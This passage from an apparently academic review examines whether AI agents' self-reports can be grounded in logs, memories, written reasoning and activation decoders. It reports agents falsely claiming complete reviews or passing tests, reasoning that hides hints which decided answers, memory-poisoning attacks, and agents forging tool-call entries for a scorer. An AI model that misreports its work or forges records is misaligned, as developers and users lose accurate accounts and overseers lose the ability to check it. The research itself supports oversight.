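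Geiping tests grounding by requiring the report to change when the model's state changes, even if the visible text stays the same. Training has to use the model's current states, because answers collected from an earlier version would describe states the model no longer has and would teach it to guess from the text. He reports that models can learn several of these reporting tasks without losing other abilities.

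Such training tests whether models can learn to report ordinary facts about their own processing, rather than whether they notice artificial interference without training. It doesn't resolve the disagreement about second-order computation, which Geiping deliberately leaves out of his definition. A model that correctly names the expert chosen for "cat" may still be unable to explain why it answered a question as it did.

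## Self-reports based on records outside the model

When a language model fixes a bug on Monday, its parameters stay the same, and by Tuesday the activations from that work no longer exist. If someone then asks what it did, the model can only guess unless the software around it supplies a record to read. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define this kind of agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary program code. The harness assembles the text the model reads, carries out its tool requests, such as running a command or editing a file, and tracks the state of the task. It therefore determines most of what the model can find out about its own past.

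### Six kinds of store

A model can consult at least six kinds of external store about itself:

| Store | Who writes it | What it can ground | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier output in the context | The model, though users and software can insert text | What the model has written, and some of its tendencies | False statements stay in it, and software may cut old text |
| Tool and action log | The harness | Past actions and their results | Gaps, and forged entries |
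| Saved memories | Usually the model, as summaries | Actions and tendencies from earlier sessions | Lost detail, stale entries, failed searches, planted entries |
| Documentation and configuration | Developers and operators | Settings, version, available tools | Out-of-date text, or text about another version |
| Evaluation results | Testers | Tendencies | Later changes to the model, and tests unlike normal use |
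| Decoder output | A program that reads the model's activations | Recent internal states | Decoding errors, and activations that have since changed |

The other five stores are useful only if their contents reach the context. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li et al., 2025) notes that the largest context windows hold millions of tokens, but that models are more likely to overlook information in the middle than at either end. So a record may be in the context and still not affect the report.

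The model also may not have written the text that appears under its name in the context. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any model could receive another model's conversation history and continue as if it had taken part. Even text that the model did write may be a poor record of what it did. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it reported reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. That claim stays in the context, and a later report that relies on it will match what the model wrote earlier but still be wrong about how it composed the poem.

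Saved memories carry information from one session to the next. Liang and colleagues divide the work of a memory system into extracting information, updating it, retrieving it and using it. Some systems keep a list of time-stamped events, each scored for importance, while others build a tree of summaries, so that an agent can find a detail without reading everything. In a system called Reflexion, the agent writes comments on its failures and reads them before trying again.

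Problems at any stage can make a later report inaccurate or incomplete. Suppose an agent fails three times to install a program and saves the memory "This program does not install here". The memory omits the error message, and it will be out of date if an administrator fixes the problem overnight. Many systems retrieve memories by their similarity to the current question, so a question worded differently may not retrieve this one. Liang and colleagues also describe attacks that plant malicious data in an agent's memory or fill it with conflicting information.

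Evaluation results can reveal tendencies that a model would otherwise misjudge, as GPT-5.5 misjudged the effect of misleading information in experiments by Zeng and colleagues. A model with these results in its context could report its tendencies more accurately, as long as the researchers had tested that version and the new question was similar to those in the tests.

### From a log entry to a sentence

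Suppose a coding agent finishes a task with the sentence "I ran the tests and they all passed". If all goes well, the sentence comes about like this:

1. The model outputs a request to run the project's tests. At this point, the request is only text.
2. The harness recognises the request and starts the test program.
3. The test program runs 48 tests and prints "48 passed".
4. The harness saves the command, the time and the output in a log, and copies the output into the model's context.
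5. The model processes the context and outputs the sentence.

The sentence makes one claim about an action and one about an outcome. The log entry supports the first because the harness writes such an entry only when it runs a command. The printed output supports the second. To test whether the report is grounded, one could break the code so that one test fails and the output becomes "47 passed, 1 failed". If the agent still wrote that all the tests had passed, its original sentence was true but not grounded.

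Editing the log instead of the code tests only whether the report depends on the log. If someone changes the entry to "47 passed, 1 failed" and the agent reports a failure, the report depends on the log but is false, because all 48 tests passed. For a report to be grounded, the entry must depend on the fact and the report must depend on the entry.

The sentence can also mislead when the log is accurate. The agent may have edited another file after running the tests, so the result applies to an earlier version of the code. It may have run only 48 of the project's 300 tests, or none. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) gives a real example of an agent that reported "All tests pass". The relevant part of its log contained twelve actions, and the only commands were text searches through the test files.

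### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects. On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions in the log. When another model tried to reconstruct the types of action in each log from the report alone, its average score was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

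The figure of 9.4 per cent mostly reflects how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 4 of 59 actions, about 7 per cent. If an agent searches the code twenty times and reports "I searched for uses of the old function", nineteen of the searches count as omitted.

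A report that listed every action would be as long as the log, and few people would want to read that a file was opened twice. Unlike a false statement, an omission misleads only if readers would take silence to mean that nothing of the kind happened. They would probably expect a report to mention a deleted folder, for example, but not every folder the agent looked in. The omission rate counts both omissions equally. It was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it is a weak sign of trouble.

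The researchers extracted 20,641 claims from the reports. They classified 62.7 per cent as claims about actions, 32.0 per cent as claims about outcomes and 5.3 per cent as claims about what the agent had not done. Their counts for each type add up to 20,472, and the percentages fit that total. Outcome claims such as "the bug is fixed" are harder to check against a log, which records the commands an agent ran but may not show whether they worked.

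The study does not establish how many of the claims were false. When simple rules couldn't match a claim, the researchers used a language model to check whether the log supported it. In a check of 99 such claims, the model marked 66 as supported, while a person reading the same logs found support for only 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions about truth from the model's labels. They also used the model to help match claims to actions, but they argue that accepting too many matches could only make the reports look more complete than they were.

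They also compared reports with the plans that agents had stated earlier. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to resemble the log more than the plan, but the further the agent departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. The comparison is coarse because it uses only the order of six broad types of action. This pattern may arise because an agent's context contains both what it intended to do and what it did, and the agent draws on the wrong one when it writes its report.

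### Reports that contradict the record

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents had read every file they were supposed to review, which software can check. They set five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a review of a collection of mathematical proofs, and prompted the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. All the files for a task would fit in each model's context window. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it had entered the agent's context through a tool.

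Eight proprietary models worked in their makers' own command-line programs, and four models with public parameters worked in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks. This gave 1,140 runs. In 67.9 per cent of them, the agent left at least one file unread. A separate model then classified the reports from these incomplete reviews:

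| Model | Runs with a file unread | Of these: gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Complete review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
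| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All runs | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it claims the review was complete or doesn't mention that it was incomplete. By this standard, 80.4 per cent of such reports were misleading. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had read something from every file.

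The agents usually had the evidence against these claims in their context, in their tool calls and the results. But no single line, like "1 failed", contradicted the claims. To discover that it had skipped a file, an agent had to compare the list of files with those it had opened. The experiment doesn't show whether agents failed to make this comparison or made it and reported something else. It also didn't test agents without tool records, so it doesn't show how much the records helped.

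Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, though they did not test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and the company began rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. In the three later GPT-5.6 models, 93.6 per cent of reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

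Agents can also delegate work to subagents, which are further runs of a model with their own contexts. When the researchers required six of the models to do this, the agents covered more files. But 83 to 100 per cent of each model's reports on incomplete reviews still did not disclose the gap. When work is delegated, the main agent may have only the subagent's account of it, and that account can also be misleading. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

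These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they made the collections of files large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Even so, the results show that agents can often fail to use a record they have. In about four out of five incomplete reviews, an ordinary program could have made a comparison that revealed a gap the report did not disclose.

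A similar difference appears when models can look up facts about the world. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five older commercial models web search and asked them about recent news. Mistral Small used search on only 39 of 191 questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used it on more than 90 per cent of the questions.

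### Inferring the temperature from the text

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software chooses each token from the probabilities a language model computes. The higher the temperature, the more often the software picks unlikely tokens. The model has no direct access to this setting, but it could learn the value from a configuration record or try to infer it from the effect on its own text.

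Comșa and Shanahan tried the second method with Gemini 1.0 Pro. When they asked the model for its temperature, it usually answered that it had none. They then told it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting affected the text and the model's reasoning about the text led to its report.

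Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested how reliable this chain is. They asked four newer models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, so the wording of the request affected the report much more than the temperature setting did.

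In a second experiment, Song and colleagues compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with other models' judgements of the same sentences. Models had no advantage in judging their own text, and neither they nor the other models did better than chance. So there was no sign of privileged access, and a single sentence was also a poor record of the temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) takes the result to mean that an outside model can infer the temperature too, but the chance-level judgements do not support that.

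Song and colleagues argue that even a correct inference of this kind would not be introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then report a fever correctly, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. The report is still grounded, because a different temperature would have led to a different reading. Similarly, the harness could put the current setting in a language model's context. The model could then report the exact value, as long as the harness updated the record whenever someone changed the setting.

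### Written reasoning as a record of causes

An action log shows what an agent did but not why it gave a particular answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the model writes this record itself and can leave out something that affected the answer.

Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in an earlier study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young tested 12 models with public parameters on 498 questions and found rates between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was 53.9 per cent across all the models for hints that appealed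 to a person's opinion.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement when they answer. The difference could also arise because a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a reader who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

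The problem persists in newer models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on science questions. They measured how often a model followed a wrong hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer without a hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints the model had to decode by calculation, the difference was close to zero for most models and about 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these harder hints but almost always acknowledged them.

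When a model's written reasoning omits a hint that influenced its answer, the reasoning may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that no short text could describe everything that influences a network's answer. They sampled many responses to each question from three small models. Among 16 responses in which Gemma 3 4B followed a professor's hint, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent. That chance stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models, and extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

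These results show that the omission sometimes results from selecting what to include, but they don't help a reader who has only one response. If the hint decided the answer, omitting it is also more serious than omitting a routine search from a report on coding work. People read the reasoning to find out why the model gave its answer, and without the hint they will probably attribute the answer to the reasons that do appear.

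Written reasoning can also have the opposite fault of including steps that did not influence the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that a model may reach its answer by a shortcut that happens to agree with the steps it wrote. To rule this out, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Zaman and Srivastava ran a related test on responses that didn't mention the hint, replacing all the reasoning with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 per cent. So written reasoning can contribute to the answer even when it omits an important cause.

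Training can make the record less complete. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems that came with hints. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints increasingly often, but its reasoning still rarely mentioned them. Under four modified training methods, the reasoning mentioned the hints much more often.

Users may not see the original reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's activations, its raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that users see. Each step away from the activations can lose or distort information. A summary might leave out the point where the model changed its conclusion.

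### Text decoded from activations

A decoder is a program outside the model that turns activations into words or labels. One simple kind is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property of the activations. Another is the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities using the step the model normally applies to its last layer. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens to trace concepts related to a hint inside a model whose written reasoning did not mention the hint.

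If the harness put such output into the context, a model could report on states that it can't otherwise put into words. In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, for example, a model early in training could have located the disturbed sentence by reading the classifier's output.

But it is hard to know what a decoder has detected. Li and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model its own earlier reasoning about security problems in code. They trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether the reasoning included certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes were quite accurate, but so were classifiers that had only the text. The probes may therefore have detected words the model had just read rather than the computation behind its answer.

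Li and colleagues tested whether the pattern that one probe relied on affects the model's verdict by removing that pattern. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed each of five random patterns. This suggests that the pattern affects the verdict, but the difference is modest.

Decoder output also goes out of date quickly, because it describes the activations at one moment and the model computes new ones when it reads the description. A report in the past tense, such as "I was undecided between two answers", can still be correct.

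### When a record can ground a report

A report that a model reads from a trustworthy log can be grounded without being introspection. In the test example, the result causes the log entry, which causes the model's sentence. Lindsey's criteria exclude such a report because the information passes through text. The report also involves no privileged access, because any capable reader of the log could write the same sentence. Comșa and Shanahan's broader definition would include some reports from records, if they describe an internal state. Whether the report is grounded doesn't depend on which definition is used. The lack of privileged access is an advantage in practice, since a developer can open the log and check the report.

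The report is grounded in the fact only if the following conditions hold:

1. The record is about the system that is making the report, and not about another model, version or session.
2. The fact determines the entry, so a different fact would have produced a different entry.
3. For claims such as "I read every file" or "I deleted nothing", the record covers every event of that kind. Otherwise a missing entry proves nothing.
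4. The fact has not changed since the entry, or the report gives the time it refers to. Von Neumann's tape fails this condition when a component breaks.
5. The report depends on the entry, and would change if the entry did.

The second condition is easier to meet if the system can't write to its own log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation and found clear evidence of forged tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents had expected a scorer to inspect the transcripts. Reports based on the forged entries could have matched the transcripts and still been false.

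Even a log that meets all these conditions does not yet contain the report that the model is writing. This is Ryle's point about commentary, and it matters whenever a report is meant to cover everything. If an agent has sent three messages and writes "I have sent you three messages", the log supports the sentence, but the sentence becomes false when the agent sends it. The agent can avoid this by writing "three messages before this one" or "four, including this one". The second wording works because sending the message adds exactly one to the total, whatever the message contains.

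When the agent gives a fuller account of its actions, it can state the last entry the account covers, such as entry 212. The harness can then save the account as entry 213, and the next account can include it.
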